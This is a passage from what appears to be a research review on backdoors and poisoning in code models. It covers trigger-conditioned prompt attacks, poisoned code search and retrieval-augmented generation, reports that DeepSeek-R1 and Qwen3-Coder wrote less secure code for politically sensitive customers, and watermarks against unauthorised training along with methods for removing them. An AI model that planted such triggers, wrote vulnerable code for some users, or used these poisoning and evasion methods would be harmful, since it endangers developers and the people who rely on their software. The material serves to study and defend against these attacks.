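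| GPT-5.5 | 55.2% | 42.6% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 90.4% | 69.7% | 99.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 89.7% | 83.5% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 80.3% | 79.3% | 87.1% |
| GLM 5.2 | – | 68.8% | 86.2% |

GPT-5.5's 4.1% is for the version of the attack that also asks the model to invent a plausible justification. Two simpler versions succeeded on the same questions 44% and 60% of the time. When writing programs, GPT-5.5 also produced the harmful addition in 34.5% of cases without the trigger, so the trigger controlled its behaviour only loosely. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 5.2% of such cases.

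An attacker who can rewrite the prompt hardly needs a trigger, although a conditional instruction might look less suspicious than an open request for harmful code. Two developers who reviewed the altered prompts and the models' answers identified the trigger in 8 of 10 cases when the model had no instruction to hide it, and in 30% to 40% of cases when it had one. Comparing the user's prompt with the one the model received would be more reliable, because the attack has to add examples and instructions to the text.

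## Poisoned code search and retrieval

A programmer who needs a function can describe it in plain English and use a search engine to find an existing one. An attacker who backdoors the search model can make a vulnerable function rank higher for chosen queries. Some coding tools also run these searches themselves and pass the results to a code-generation model as examples, so the vulnerability can end up in generated code.

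### How a search model ranks code

Older search engines match keywords. Neural code search turns the query and every snippet into vectors (lists of numbers) and ranks the snippets by how closely their vectors point in the query's direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

s(*q*, *c*) = (*q* · *c*) / (|*q*| × |*c*|).

The engine can compute the snippets' vectors in advance, so only the query needs processing at search time.

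The model learns from pairs of descriptions and code. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, train theirs to minimise the following loss for each description *q* and its code *c*:

−log [ exp(s(*q*, *c*)/τ) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(s(*q*, *c*<sub>j</sub>)/τ) ].

The sum runs over all the snippets in a training batch, and τ controls how sharply the loss separates them. The loss falls as a description moves closer to its own code and further from the other snippets. If an attacker puts the same odd marker into code whose descriptions contain the word "file", the marker helps the model pick the right code out of the batch, so the model learns to associate the word with the marker.

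An invented example with three-number vectors shows how poisoning changes the search ranking. Before poisoning, the query "read a file" has the vector (3, 4, 0), a good snippet has (4, 3, 0) and a vulnerable one has (4, 0, 0). The good snippet ranks first, with a cosine similarity to the query of 0.96 against 0.60. The poisoned model adds 5 to the third number of any query containing "file" and of any snippet containing the marker. The query becomes (3, 4, 5) and the vulnerable snippet, with the marker, becomes (4, 0, 5), so the vulnerable snippet now ranks first, by 0.82 to 0.68. The query "read a document" has the vector (3, 4, 0) both before and after poisoning, so the good snippet still ranks first for it.

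| Snippet | Clean model, "read a file" | Poisoned model, "read a file" | Poisoned model, "read a document" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Vulnerable, with marker | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.37 |

The vulnerable snippet now ranks first only for queries that contain the chosen word. It drops in the ranking for other queries because part of its vector points in a direction that their vectors don't share.

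The backdoor needs a target word in the query and a trigger in the snippet. The attacker controls only the snippet, so the target should be a word that programmers often search for. The attacker also has to get the vulnerable snippet into the collection being searched, which rules out most private codebases.

### Dead code as the trigger

Wan, Zhang and colleagues, in *You See What I Want You to See* (2022), were the first to try a backdoor attack on neural code search. They chose the targets "file" and "data" from the most frequent words in the descriptions of 457,461 Python functions. Their trigger was a dead-code logging loop. One payload left a file open, and another passed a user's input to the operating system's command line.

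They took snippets from around the middle of the results list, added the trigger and measured their new positions. The table gives the results for "file" with 6.2% of the training data poisoned. Positions are percentages of the way down the list. BiRNN is an older recurrent design, and neither it nor the Transformer was pretrained on code.

| Search model | Position before | Position after | In top five after | Position for other queries after | Search quality before | Search quality after |
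|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiRNN | 50.4% | 4.4% | 73.0% | 82.7% | 0.191 | 0.164 |
| Transformer | 48.9% | 7.9% | 5.2% | 67.5% | 0.578 | 0.577 |
| CodeBERT | 43.8% | 29.1% | 0% | 53.0% | 0.929 | 0.918 |

Search quality is measured by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the correct snippet. A model that always ranked the correct snippet fifth would score 0.2, so BiRNN was a poor search engine even before the attack. The attack worked best on BiRNN, the weakest model, and barely worked on CodeBERT, the strongest. CodeBERT was easier to attack when the target was "data", where the average position reached 13.8%, but almost nothing reached the top five.

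The attack hardly affected performance on ordinary searches. BiRNN's score did fall by a seventh, but when the researchers generated a different logging loop for each function, the score stayed at 0.191 and the attack worked slightly better.

The 6.2% poison rate is harder to achieve than it sounds, because it meant putting the trigger in every training function described with the word "file". When only three-quarters of those functions carried it, BiRNN put the vulnerable snippet in the top five for 11% of queries instead of 73%, probably because the remaining clean examples weakened the association between the word and the trigger. An outsider can publish new functions about files, but full coverage would also require adding the trigger's logging loop to everyone else's.

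### A trigger inside a name

In *Backdooring Neural Code Search*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced BADCODE, an attack that replaces the dead code with a few letters added to a function or variable name, as a programmer might rename `function()` to `function_aux()`. Each target word has its own trigger, chosen from fragments that often occur in code described with that word but not in code described with other common words. Random fragments worked badly, and one lowered the snippet's rank in the search results.

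The researchers attacked CodeBERT and CodeT5 with the targets "file", "data" and "return", poisoning between 5% and 12% of the training data. As before, they started with snippets near the middle of the list. The averages over the six combinations were:

| Trigger | Average position | In top five | Search quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, clean model | 47.4% | – | 0.928 |
| Same dead code | 27.7% | 0.03% | 0.924 |
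| Generated dead code | 31.4% | 0% | 0.925 |
| BADCODE, one fragment | 11.1% | 1.58% | 0.923 |
| BADCODE, five fragments | 23.2% | 0% | 0.918 |

BADCODE also needed less poisoned data. With "file" as the target and 1.6% of the data poisoned, it moved snippets to 31.6% on CodeBERT, a better result than dead code achieved with 6.2% poisoned.

The paper's abstract reports a place in the top 11%, but few programmers read that far down a long list. The test is also odd because it starts with a snippet from the middle of the ranking, which probably has little to do with the query. A sensible attacker would plant a function that does what people are looking for. When the researchers started with the snippet in 11th place, BADCODE moved it into the top ten for 79% of queries and into the top five for 40%, compared with 65% and 21% for dead code. The top-five figures are more informative, because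 a snippet in 11th place has to rise only one position to enter the top ten.

One example query was about checking whether a web address was valid. The clean model ranked a function with a known denial-of-service flaw 13th, and the backdoored model ranked it first.

### Do people notice the trigger?

Sun and colleagues asked six computer science undergraduates to look for triggers in 100 code snippets, 25 of which contained one. None of the students knew about backdoors beforehand. Three received a briefing on backdoors in image models and three on backdoors in language models, and each group decided by majority vote.

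The first group found 23 of the 25 snippets with generated dead code, and the second found all of them. With BADCODE, they found 8 and 10. The F1 scores, which also penalise false positives, were 0.87 and 0.98 for dead code and between 0.35 and 0.46 for BADCODE. In the BADCODE tests, between 38% and 55% of the snippets the students flagged were poisoned, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, so the altered names were somewhat noticeable.

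The study was very small, with only six students. It also tested whether people could spot the trigger, but a programmer about to copy a function has more reason to look for the flaw. Someone who has never heard of BADCODE could still notice that a function leaves a file open.

### When a model writes from the search results

In retrieval-augmented code generation, a search model finds snippets related to the request, and the software adds them to the prompt. The programmer may never see them. Only a few snippets fit in the prompt, so a planted one has to rank near the top, and the earlier attacks rarely get one that high. When Li and colleagues tested these attacks with ten vulnerable snippets planted among about 22,000 functions, the dead-code trigger got one into the top five for at most 3.7% of the targeted queries, and BADCODE for at most 2.3%.

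The researchers' own attack, VenomRACG, achieved 37% to 51%. It combines model poisoning with a poisoned library, since the researchers assume that the attacker trains and publishes the search model. Its main improvement is that, during training, the trigger replaces the variable name whose removal changes the snippet's vector most, which leaves the model less of the original meaning to rely on. Replacing names closer in meaning to the trigger instead lowered one top-five rate from 50% to 16%. Knowing the library's contents gave the attacker no consistent advantage.

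GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 then wrote code with the top ten results in the prompt. Depending on the target word, 24% to 42% of their answers to targeted queries were vulnerable. The paper compares this with 17.6% for GPT-4o and 7.6% for DeepSeek-R1 without an attack, but that comparison probably overstates the effect of VenomRACG, especially for DeepSeek-R1. With BADCODE, the planted snippets reached the top ten for at most 4% of targeted queries, yet 18% to 26% of the answers were vulnerable. Something other than the planted code, perhaps the choice of queries, must explain most of those vulnerable answers.

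### Poisoning only the library

An attacker can also plant code that an unmodified search model will retrieve. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, using real vulnerable functions from open-source projects. When the attacker knew the query and planted one closely matching function, the share of vulnerable answers rose from 26% to 42% for GPT-4o and from 29% to 48% for CodeLlama. Planting up to nine functions added about five percentage points.

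With keyword search, the same attack raised the rates only from 27% to 30% and from 27% to 33%. The attacker had picked the functions by vector similarity, and keyword search retrieved them for 5% of queries, compared with 38% for neural search. The attack was also much less effective when the attacker didn't know the queries. With neural search, even planting vulnerable code equal to a fifth of the library raised CodeLlama's rate only to 36%.

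In *CodePoisonRAG*, Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026) write the vulnerable code to suit the expected request instead of searching for a match. They start with a secure function, such as one that downloads a log file, and remove the check that makes it safe, but the function still does its job. They also add a comment falsely stating that the code handles the danger.

They made 85 such snippets in Java and C, covering ten types of weakness, and added them to a library of 12,053 secure functions, so the planted code made up 0.7% of the total. Each snippet had one matching request, and the search put the top three results in the prompt. All 85 snippets ranked in the top three for their own requests.

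As a control, the researchers replaced the planted snippets with harmless counterparts and reran the requests with Code Llama only. The table shows how many of the 85 answers contained the intended weakness. CodeGuarder is a defence that adds security advice to the prompt.

| Model writing the code | Harmless snippets | Planted snippets | Planted snippets with CodeGuarder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 13B | 25 | 79 | 60 |
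| Qwen 3.5 9B | – | 68 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | – | 68 | 51 |

The planted snippets raised the number of vulnerable answers from Code Llama by 54. The effect varied a lot by weakness. For input validation in C, the count rose from 0 to 10 out of 10, but for unsafe loading of data in Java it rose only from 3 to 5. Without the false comments, 77 answers were still vulnerable, so the comments hardly mattered and the models were evidently copying the code.

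This attack puts no backdoor in any model. It alters neither the search model nor the model that writes the code, so deleting the planted snippets from the library ends their effect on later answers. Code Llama would presumably still go back to about 25 vulnerable answers in 85, and code that programmers have already accepted would need fixing separately. Deleting the planted snippets is not enough with a backdoored search model like VenomRACG's, because the model would favour the next snippet that carried the trigger.

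The retrieval rate was perfect in large part because every request in the test describes what its planted snippet does. The exact wording mattered less. When Gadey and colleagues paraphrased the requests, the search still found all 85 snippets, and Code Llama wrote 78 vulnerable answers. But on 50 programming tasks that the attacker had not anticipated, a planted snippet reached the prompt in only 8 cases, and 6 of those answers were vulnerable. A real attacker would have to guess what people will ask for. In a library much larger than 12,053 functions, a planted snippet would also have to outrank more benign code to take one of the three places.

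The counts also depend on which model judges the answers. The researchers used GLM-5.1 to decide whether each answer was vulnerable, and it labeled 68 of Qwen's 85 answers vulnerable. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 labeled all 85 vulnerable. The gap between planted and harmless snippets is more reliable than either total, though the researchers measured it on only one model, from 2023. They did not test any of the large commercial models that most programmers use.

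## Released models that write weaker code for some users

In the experiments described so far, researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so they knew the models had them. Someone testing a released model has to infer from its behaviour whether it has one. Two security companies tested popular Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, in this way and found that each wrote weaker code for some customers than for others. Neither company could show that anyone had caused the difference deliberately.

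### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive groups

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) covers the full DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. The testers ran the downloadable weights directly, so filters on DeepSeek's service could not affect the answers. Their system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's request) began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code". They added a type of customer (such as a financial institution), a place or group (such as Tibet), or both. None of these additions was relevant to the programming task.

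The researchers ran each combination of 50 tasks and 121 versions of the system prompt five times, which gave 30,250 responses per model. Another language model scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). It identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy when checked against a person's scores for 85 responses.

With no additions to the prompt, 19% of R1's code was vulnerable. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%. The relative increase is 43%, and the absolute increase is 8.2 percentage points. Mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure, but CrowdStrike gives no rates for these cases.

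CrowdStrike then asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community. R1 built a working site but left out authentication, so anyone could open the admin panel. Every repetition had severe flaws, while websites for a football fan club had milder ones. The post doesn't give the number of repetitions, so this is more an illustration than a measurement.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. Sometimes it called the group sensitive in its reasoning, planned the program in detail anyway, and then replied with a one-line refusal.

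The Washington Post published earlier figures from this research in September 2025. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* puts the baseline in those figures at about 23%, and Tom's Hardware reports 42.1% for Islamic State projects. The highest published rate is therefore for a group that almost every government opposes, not just China's.

### Qwen3-Coder and the US defence contractor

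Hirundo tested the 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder by attacking the programs it wrote. As Luria describes, the company had the model repeatedly build the same web service, with registration, login and storage for a private text, changing only the phrase that named the customer. The task came from BaxBench, a public benchmark that runs each program and tries ready-made attacks on it. A program counted as hackable if at least one attack worked.

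Hirundo generated 190 apps for each named customer and 380 neutral control apps, half with no customer and half for a football fan club. It also generated 70 apps for each of three prompts with a security instruction. Luria's headline figures are relative, but *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), by the anoni.net community, gives the underlying rates.

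| Customer and flaw | Rate | Compared with | Rate | Difference in points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US defence contractor, hackable | 70% | Chinese defence contractor | 59% | 11 | 19% |
| US defence contractor, hackable despite security instruction | 74% | Neutral, same instruction | 59% | 15 | 27% |
| Hong Kong democracy group, leaks private texts | Nearly half | Neutral | About a third | About 10 | 28% |

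In Hirundo's statistical tests, each gap was unlikely to be due to chance, but the sizes of the gaps are imprecise. With 190 apps in each group, the 11-point gap has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The three main results also each use a different comparison. Hirundo chose this task because it had shown the clearest gap in a small trial of 11 tasks, so the result may not hold for other kinds of software.

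For most users, the model's overall failure rate matters more than the difference between customers. Uren (2026) points out in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* that even the better-treated customer got an app that failed more than half the time, so anyone using this model's code needs other checks anyway.

### Attempts to repeat the results

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a researcher posting as gersonkroiz describes several failed attempts to reproduce the CrowdStrike result. In one attempt, the grading model rated 85% of R1's code as vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for a trigger to raise the rate. The researcher had no security background and noted that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its experiment.

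To avoid relying on a grading model, gersonkroiz also tried two of the triggers and a control on 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a test set that uses static analysis, and found no noticeable difference. But even with 282 samples for each prompt, a test would miss a real difference like CrowdStrike's about a third of the time. The failure to reproduce CrowdStrike's finding is a reason to doubt it, but doesn't refute it.

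*What's in America's Code?* (2026), by the large US government contractor Booz Allen, tested newer models in May 2026, before the Hirundo study. It compared the code each model wrote with and without a statement that the code was for a US federal agency. With the statement, Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130%, MiniMax M2.5's by 20% and DeepSeek V4-Pro's by 5%. Kimi K2.5's score didn't change, and the score of Claude Opus 4.6, the only American model, fell by 18%. These are relative changes in an aggregate score, not in the share of programs with a flaw.

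The Qwen result is in the same direction as Hirundo's, but the 130% figure is hard to rely on. According to the technical appendix, Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs because the models refused so many requests. That leaves an average of about 200 per model, spread over eight tasks and 27 triggers, and neither document gives a margin of error. Refusals could also distort the comparison by removing the requests each model was most likely to refuse.

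There is little evidence on Western models. CrowdStrike compared R1 with models from many providers, but its post covers only two from Western companies and gives their baselines without showing how much the triggers changed their code. Hirundo tested only Qwen. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemini 2.5 descriptions of different users and found no systematic effect on security. For GPT-OSS-120B, a static analysis tool flagged 48 issues with a neutral prompt and between 34 and 71 with the personas. The highest count is 48% above neutral, a relative difference as large as CrowdStrike's, even though there was no systematic effect. However, the personas were demographic rather than political, and nearly all the issues were minor.

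The companies behind the four Chinese models in the Booz Allen study, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, did not respond to questions from Fox News. As of 1 November 2026, the anoni.net community had found no response from the Qwen team to Hirundo's study and no independent replication of it.

### Why a customer's name might change the code

None of the testers claims to have found a planted backdoor. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests a form of emergent misalignment, in which training on something else led R1 to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so DeepSeek's training may have given R1 negative associations with certain groups, which then affected the code it wrote for them.

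Some testers go further in other statements. Adam Meyers, a senior CrowdStrike executive quoted by Cyber Daily, used the term "Loyal Language Model" for a model whose performance depends on politics. Booz Allen says it has no proof that the flaws are intentional, yet warns that ordinary tools cannot catch "this level of tradecraft". Luria compares Qwen3-Coder to a sleeper agent and blames its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, but an appendix to the Hirundo study states that the findings cannot establish whether anyone introduced the gap on purpose.

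The behaviour would make a poor backdoor. When triggered, Tran and colleagues' input-validation backdoor produced the flaw in about nine in ten relevant real scripts, whereas R1's code for the Tibetan control system was vulnerable only about a quarter of the time. An attacker might accept a weak effect to avoid suspicion, but someone who can already break into 59% of Qwen's apps gains little from raising that to 70%. In one CrowdStrike example, R1's payment code for a Tibetan financial institution was not valid PHP, and a program that doesn't run gives an attacker no way in. R1 also refused almost half the requests for Falun Gong, and a refusal gives an attacker no code to exploit.

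A side effect of political training fits the R1 results better, especially the refusals. The Qwen study also offers some support for this explanation. Hirundo gave the model extra training to remove its political bias, which cut the share of censored or biased answers on the company's own test from 46.6% to 4.0%. After that training, the three coding gaps were no longer significant.

Luria presents this as proof that the weakness is in the weights, but there was already little doubt of that, because Hirundo ran the model itself and changed only the customer's name. The result is more interesting because it implies that the political answers and the coding gap may share a cause. But another comparison still showed a significant gap between the US contractor and the neutral customer, and retraining can change a model's code for unrelated reasons. Hirundo also sells this kind of modification.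 A good control would be a copy of Qwen with the same amount of retraining on a non-political subject.

Lennart Heim, an independent AI researcher, also considers a side effect the more likely explanation. He told Fox News that it was "pretty implausible" that Chinese developers had deliberately planted sleeper agents with these triggers, and that the difference was probably not large in practice. Łukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Fox News that Booz Allen's evidence was not enough to verify its causal claims.

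A model could also pick up such a difference from ordinary code, without any political training. If public code for small campaign groups tends to be less careful than code for banks, a model trained to predict what usually comes next will reproduce the difference. This could explain some of the results for activist groups. It is a less convincing explanation of Qwen's result for a US defence contractor, since there is no obvious reason for public code for American contractors to be worse than code for Chinese ones.

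Chance could account for part of the R1 result. CrowdStrike had 250 responses for each version of the prompt. By a rough calculation, even if the additions had no effect, three or four of the 120 altered prompts would differ from the baseline by as much as the Tibet example did. Chance is less likely to explain a consistent effect across many prompts about the same group. The published list of additions suggests that CrowdStrike combined each place or group with 12 settings. That would give 3,000 responses for each, enough to detect a difference of two or three points. Publishing the average for each place or group would largely settle how much of the result is due to chance.

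The grading model is another possible source of error. Code for a Tibetan customer may mention Tibet, and that word could bias the grader. CrowdStrike reports only the grader's overall accuracy, so it is unclear whether it made more errors for some groups. Hirundo's working attacks avoid this problem.

### Evidence that would separate a backdoor from a bias

The training data would be the most direct evidence of whether someone planted a backdoor, but CrowdStrike and Hirundo had only the finished models. A planted backdoor should leave examples that pair the customer's name with insecure code and similar requests for other customers with secure code. If the model had learned the difference from political training, the coding examples would show no such pattern.

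Comparing versions of a model is more practical when the developer has released several. If the gap in code quality between users already exists after pretraining, political fine-tuning cannot have caused it, and correlations in public code become a more likely cause. A gap that first appears after fine-tuning could be a side effect of the fine-tuning or could have been planted during it.

CrowdStrike found biases similar to R1's, and often stronger, in a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama on R1's answers. Testing the original Llama with the same prompts would show whether the bias came from those answers. If it did, a broad bias would be more likely than a narrow backdoor, because Liang and colleagues found that a backdoor's payload seldom appears in a model's answers to ordinary questions.

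Testers can also vary the trigger. A backdoor tied to the phrase "US defence contractor" might disappear if the prompt named a particular American arms company instead, whereas a learned attitude should carry over to paraphrases and similar groups. R1's reaction to several unrelated groups, including Islamic State, looks more like a learned attitude. A sudden switch at one exact phrase would be strong evidence of planting, but a broad reaction doesn't rule planting out, because an attacker can also train a broad trigger. Scanning for unknown triggers is also limited, because it can find triggers that nobody planted.

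The types of flaws could help distinguish deliberate sabotage from carelessness. An attacker would want the same exploitable mistake each time, or at least one that is easy to find from outside. Careless code should contain a mixture of errors, many of them useless to an attacker. CrowdStrike and Hirundo could help check this by publishing how often each flaw appeared for each customer.

Researchers could test CrowdStrike's explanation without DeepSeek's help. They would take an open model that writes equally secure code for all users and train it, using no code, to refuse or disparage one invented group in political conversations. They would then ask it to write the same programs for that group and for other customers. If the group's programs were less secure, political training alone would be enough to produce the effect.

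## Backdoors as watermarks against unauthorised training

A code owner who plants a backdoor already knows its trigger and response, whereas CrowdStrike and Hirundo had to guess which words might change a model's code. The owner publishes code in which one quirk, the trigger, regularly precedes another, the response, and later checks whether a suspect model has learned the link. Researchers call such a backdoor a watermark. Unlike a payload, the response does no damage. It only has to be something that a model trained on other code would rarely write after the trigger.

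### CoProtector

GitHub trained Copilot on public code regardless of its licence. In response, Sun, Du and colleagues (2021) designed CoProtector, a tool that adds crafted files to a repository along with a notice telling crawlers to keep out, so crawlers that obey the notice never collect the files.

Some of the crafted functions carry the mark, which consists of two unusual features in the code and one in the comment. In one version, the code contains the names "poisoning" and "protection", and the comment contains the word "watermelon". A completion model learns to write "protection" after "poisoning", and a summarising model learns to write "watermelon" when either name appears in the code, so the owner doesn't need to know in advance what kind of model someone will train.

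Other crafted functions are meant to make the model perform worse. They contain random names, statements from unrelated functions, or comments with one word replaced by its antonym.

The CoProtector experiments used 394,471 Java functions and three models: GPT-2 for writing code, a search model and a summariser. Adding marked functions equal to 0.1% or 1% of the original data made the watermark detectable in every model within 500 queries. At 50% and 100%, GPT-2 began writing the watermark's response even without the trigger, which made the watermark harder to confirm.

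The damage to accuracy was modest. Crafted functions equal to 10% of the data caused the 7.3% loss given in the paper's introduction, but that was the largest loss among four methods on the search model. The other three caused losses of 1.1% to 3.6%. These figures may overstate the deterrent, because the researchers added only bad code, whereas a real protected repository also contains useful code.

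*Train in Vain* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that models fine-tuned on data partly poisoned by CoProtector still clearly outperformed the original model. With three of CoProtector's four methods for degrading models, almost none of the poisoned code compiled. Their alternative, FunPoison, inserts short code fragments that run without affecting the program's result. They report that poisoning 10% of a dataset this way suppresses the gains from fine-tuning, while all the code still compiles and works. FunPoison may discourage unauthorised training, but it doesn't leave a watermark that could be used to test whether a model was trained on the data.

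### CodeMark

A developer can easily spot the odd words and statements that CoProtector adds. *CodeMark* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2023) instead rewrites existing lines in ways meant to preserve their behaviour. One of its marks changes `items = []` to `items = list()` and a later `range(n)` to `range(0, n)`. Both new forms are ordinary Python, but they rarely occur together. To test a model, the owner gives it code containing `list()` and counts how often it continues with `range(0, n)`, then repeats the test with `[]` as a control.

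The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and CodeT5 (60 million parameters) on either 412,178 Python functions or 454,451 Java functions. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed between triggered and control prompts if the trigger had no effect.

| Mark | Functions marked | Share of data | p-value, GPT-2 | p-value, CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
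| Python, lists and ranges | 4,083 | 1.0% | 3 × 10<sup>−126</sup> | 0.0019 |
| Python, calls and printing | 11,086 | 2.7% | 8 × 10<sup>−13</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>−215</sup> |
| Java, empty and null checks | 4,645 | 1.0% | 1 × 10<sup>−43</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>−55</sup> |
| Java, strings and searches | 1,922 | 0.4% | 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>−30</sup> |

For unmarked models, the p-values ranged from 0.71 to 1. Marking the data reduced the models' scores for similarity to the real code by 0.6% on average. CodeMark's changes were also hard to spot. After learning how both methods worked, 22 developers flagged 15.6% of CodeMark's snippets and 70.7% of CoProtector's, compared with 10.9% of unmarked ones.

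### When does the test rule out chance?

CoProtector and CodeMark both score each answer as 1 if it contains the backdoor's target response and 0 if it doesn't, then compare the averages with a t-test. *PuzzleMark* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that Fisher's exact test suits yes-or-no results better, because it counts the possible outcomes directly and doesn't assume a bell curve.

The choice of test matters most when there are few queries. If the response appears in 4 of 10 triggered answers and none of 10 controls, the t-test gives a p-value of about 0.025, which would count as detection at the usual 5% threshold. Fisher's test gives 0.087, which is above the threshold. CoProtector reports that ten queries were often enough, so an owner who uses so few should be careful with borderline results.

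The table shows how often the response must follow the trigger for Fisher's two-sided test to give a p-value below 0.05. With more queries, a smaller difference is enough to reach this threshold.

| Responses without the trigger | Responses needed with the trigger |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 0 of 500 | 6 of 500 (1.2%) |
| 25 of 500 (5%) | 42 of 500 (8.4%) |

At a 5% threshold, the test can wrongly flag up to one in 20 unmarked models by chance. The actual false positive rate with Fisher's test is often lower, because an unmarked model that almost never writes the response is unlikely to write it six times in the triggered answers alone. Huang and colleagues ran 18 tests on unmarked models and report a false positive rate of 0%, but no positives in 18 tests is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%. The tests also involved only six separately trained models. CodeMark's eight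 tests on unmarked models add little further evidence.

Repeated testing raises the risk of a false accusation. The CodeMark paper recommends planting several marks and treating a positive result for any one of them as enough evidence of unauthorised training. If each test wrongly flags up to 5% of innocent models and the tests are independent, testing for two marks would wrongly flag up to 9.75%. An owner who checks 20 innocent models for a single mark should expect up to one false accusation.

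A much stricter threshold would solve most of this problem while losing few true detections. For a p-value below one in a million, the response would have to appear in 21 of 500 triggered answers and in none of the controls. Seven of the eight CodeMark results in the table above would still pass. The weakest PuzzleMark result on a fully marked dataset had a p-value of about 10<sup>−141</sup>, which, with 500 prompts of each kind, requires the response on at least two-thirds of the triggered prompts.

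A tiny p-value rules out chance but not other explanations. Programmers who write `list()` may also tend to write `range(0, n)`, in which case a model could learn the link from anyone's code. The owner therefore needs to run the same test on similar models that never saw the marked data. (The CodeMark paper also labels its two hypotheses the wrong way round. This probably doesn't affect the calculations, but an opposing lawyer would enjoy it.)

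### Removing the marks

CodeMark's unusual pairs of code patterns are easy to find by counting, even though people have trouble seeing them. In *DeCoMa* (2025), Xiao, Chen and colleagues replace names, numbers and nested expressions with placeholders, then look for pairs of patterns that occur together unusually often. They ignore pairs that are also common in a small set of clean code and delete every function that contains any of the remaining pairs.

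DeCoMa found all the functions marked by CoProtector and CodeMark, usually in under an hour. It also deleted about a third of the clean functions, yet models trained on the remaining code performed almost as well as before. After this cleaning, the p-values for a combination of CodeMark's two Java marks were between 0.65 and 0.87, so the owner would have had no evidence. DeCoMa deletes about as much from a dataset with no marks, so an infringer can't use it to find out whether a dataset is marked.

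PuzzleMark renames a variable by joining two earlier names instead of using fixed pairs. For example, in a function that already uses `key` and `iterator`, it renames a third variable to `key_iterator`. A model trained on such code learns to join names. To test for this, the owner replaces `iterator` with the meaningless name `unknown_token` and checks whether the model writes `key_unknown_token`.

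DeCoMa flagged 24% to 33% of PuzzleMark's watermarked functions, compared with 34% to 39% of the clean functions in the same datasets. This is partly because PuzzleMark marks simple functions, which filters like DeCoMa are less likely to flag. However, DeCoMa came first and several researchers worked on both, so PuzzleMark could have been designed with DeCoMa in mind. A filter built to detect PuzzleMark could look for variable names that join two earlier ones, and would probably find most of the marks.

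*DuCodeMark* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark designed so that removing it from the training data makes the resulting model worse. The watermark links a naming style to a double line break at the end of printed text. Some unmarked functions that return a decimal number of type `double` are also changed to return −1.0. Marked `double` functions keep their correct return values, which stops the model from learning the error. If an infringer deletes the marked functions, most of the remaining `double` examples are wrong. In one test, this reduced the share of `double` functions that the model completed correctly from 32.15% to 3.57%. The test used only seven `double` functions, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

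Reformatting the code did not remove DuCodeMark's marks, because the formatter changed the layout but not the names. Obfuscation tools, which replace names with meaningless ones, removed all the marks but made the code less useful for training. GPT-4o removed at least 96% of the marks when asked to rewrite the code, but more than a third of the rewritten samples no longer worked.

The DeCoMa and DuCodeMark papers both consider rewriting a whole dataset impractical. DeCoMa's researchers measured about 36 seconds for a 500-token sample, and at that rate CodeMark's Python set would take nearly six months. But a company would run many requests at once. At 500 tokens per function, the set would contain about 200 million tokens. Based on the prices that Yan and colleagues paid for code reviews by GPT-5 mini, reading it would cost roughly $55 to $310. Writing new code costs more than reviewing it,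 but probably not enough to deter a company. Developers also rewrite training data for other reasons, as the Qwen team did with web pages, and could remove a watermark without knowing it was there.

### Marking one project in a large corpus

An infringer may dilute marked code with a lot of other code. Researchers simulated this by marking fewer functions while keeping the dataset the same size. When they marked a tenth as many functions with CodeMark, three of the four marks were still detectable in GPT-2, but only one was detectable in CodeT5, with a p-value of 0.041. The CodeMark paper's conclusion that the method resists this much dilution is therefore too strong for CodeT5. PuzzleMark did better, with five of six marks still detectable when they appeared in only 0.1% of the functions. DuCodeMark failed three of four tests at a fifth of its normal marking rate.

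These simulations may underestimate how well a watermark works for someone who owns a whole dataset. Mixing in clean code lowers the share of marked functions but not their number, and Souly and colleagues found that the number can matter more.

Unauthorised training is harder to detect for the owner of a single project. Huang and colleagues marked one project at a time within the 412,178 Python functions. All three versions of the mark were detectable for Apache Spark, which has about 400 markable functions, and for pandas, which has about 1,000. Only one version was detectable for OSMnx, which has about 100, with a p-value of 0.029. This is weak evidence, because three independent tests at the 5% threshold could produce at least one false positive up to 14% of the time. A commercial corpus would also be far larger. The Stack v2's training set, for example, has 56 million Python files.

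CoProtector proposes that projects cooperate. Some repositories would consist entirely of crafted code, and others would only display a warning. This could make ignoring the warnings riskier, but it wouldn't help a small project prove that someone had used its code, because each owner chooses a separate mark.

### Harm to honest users

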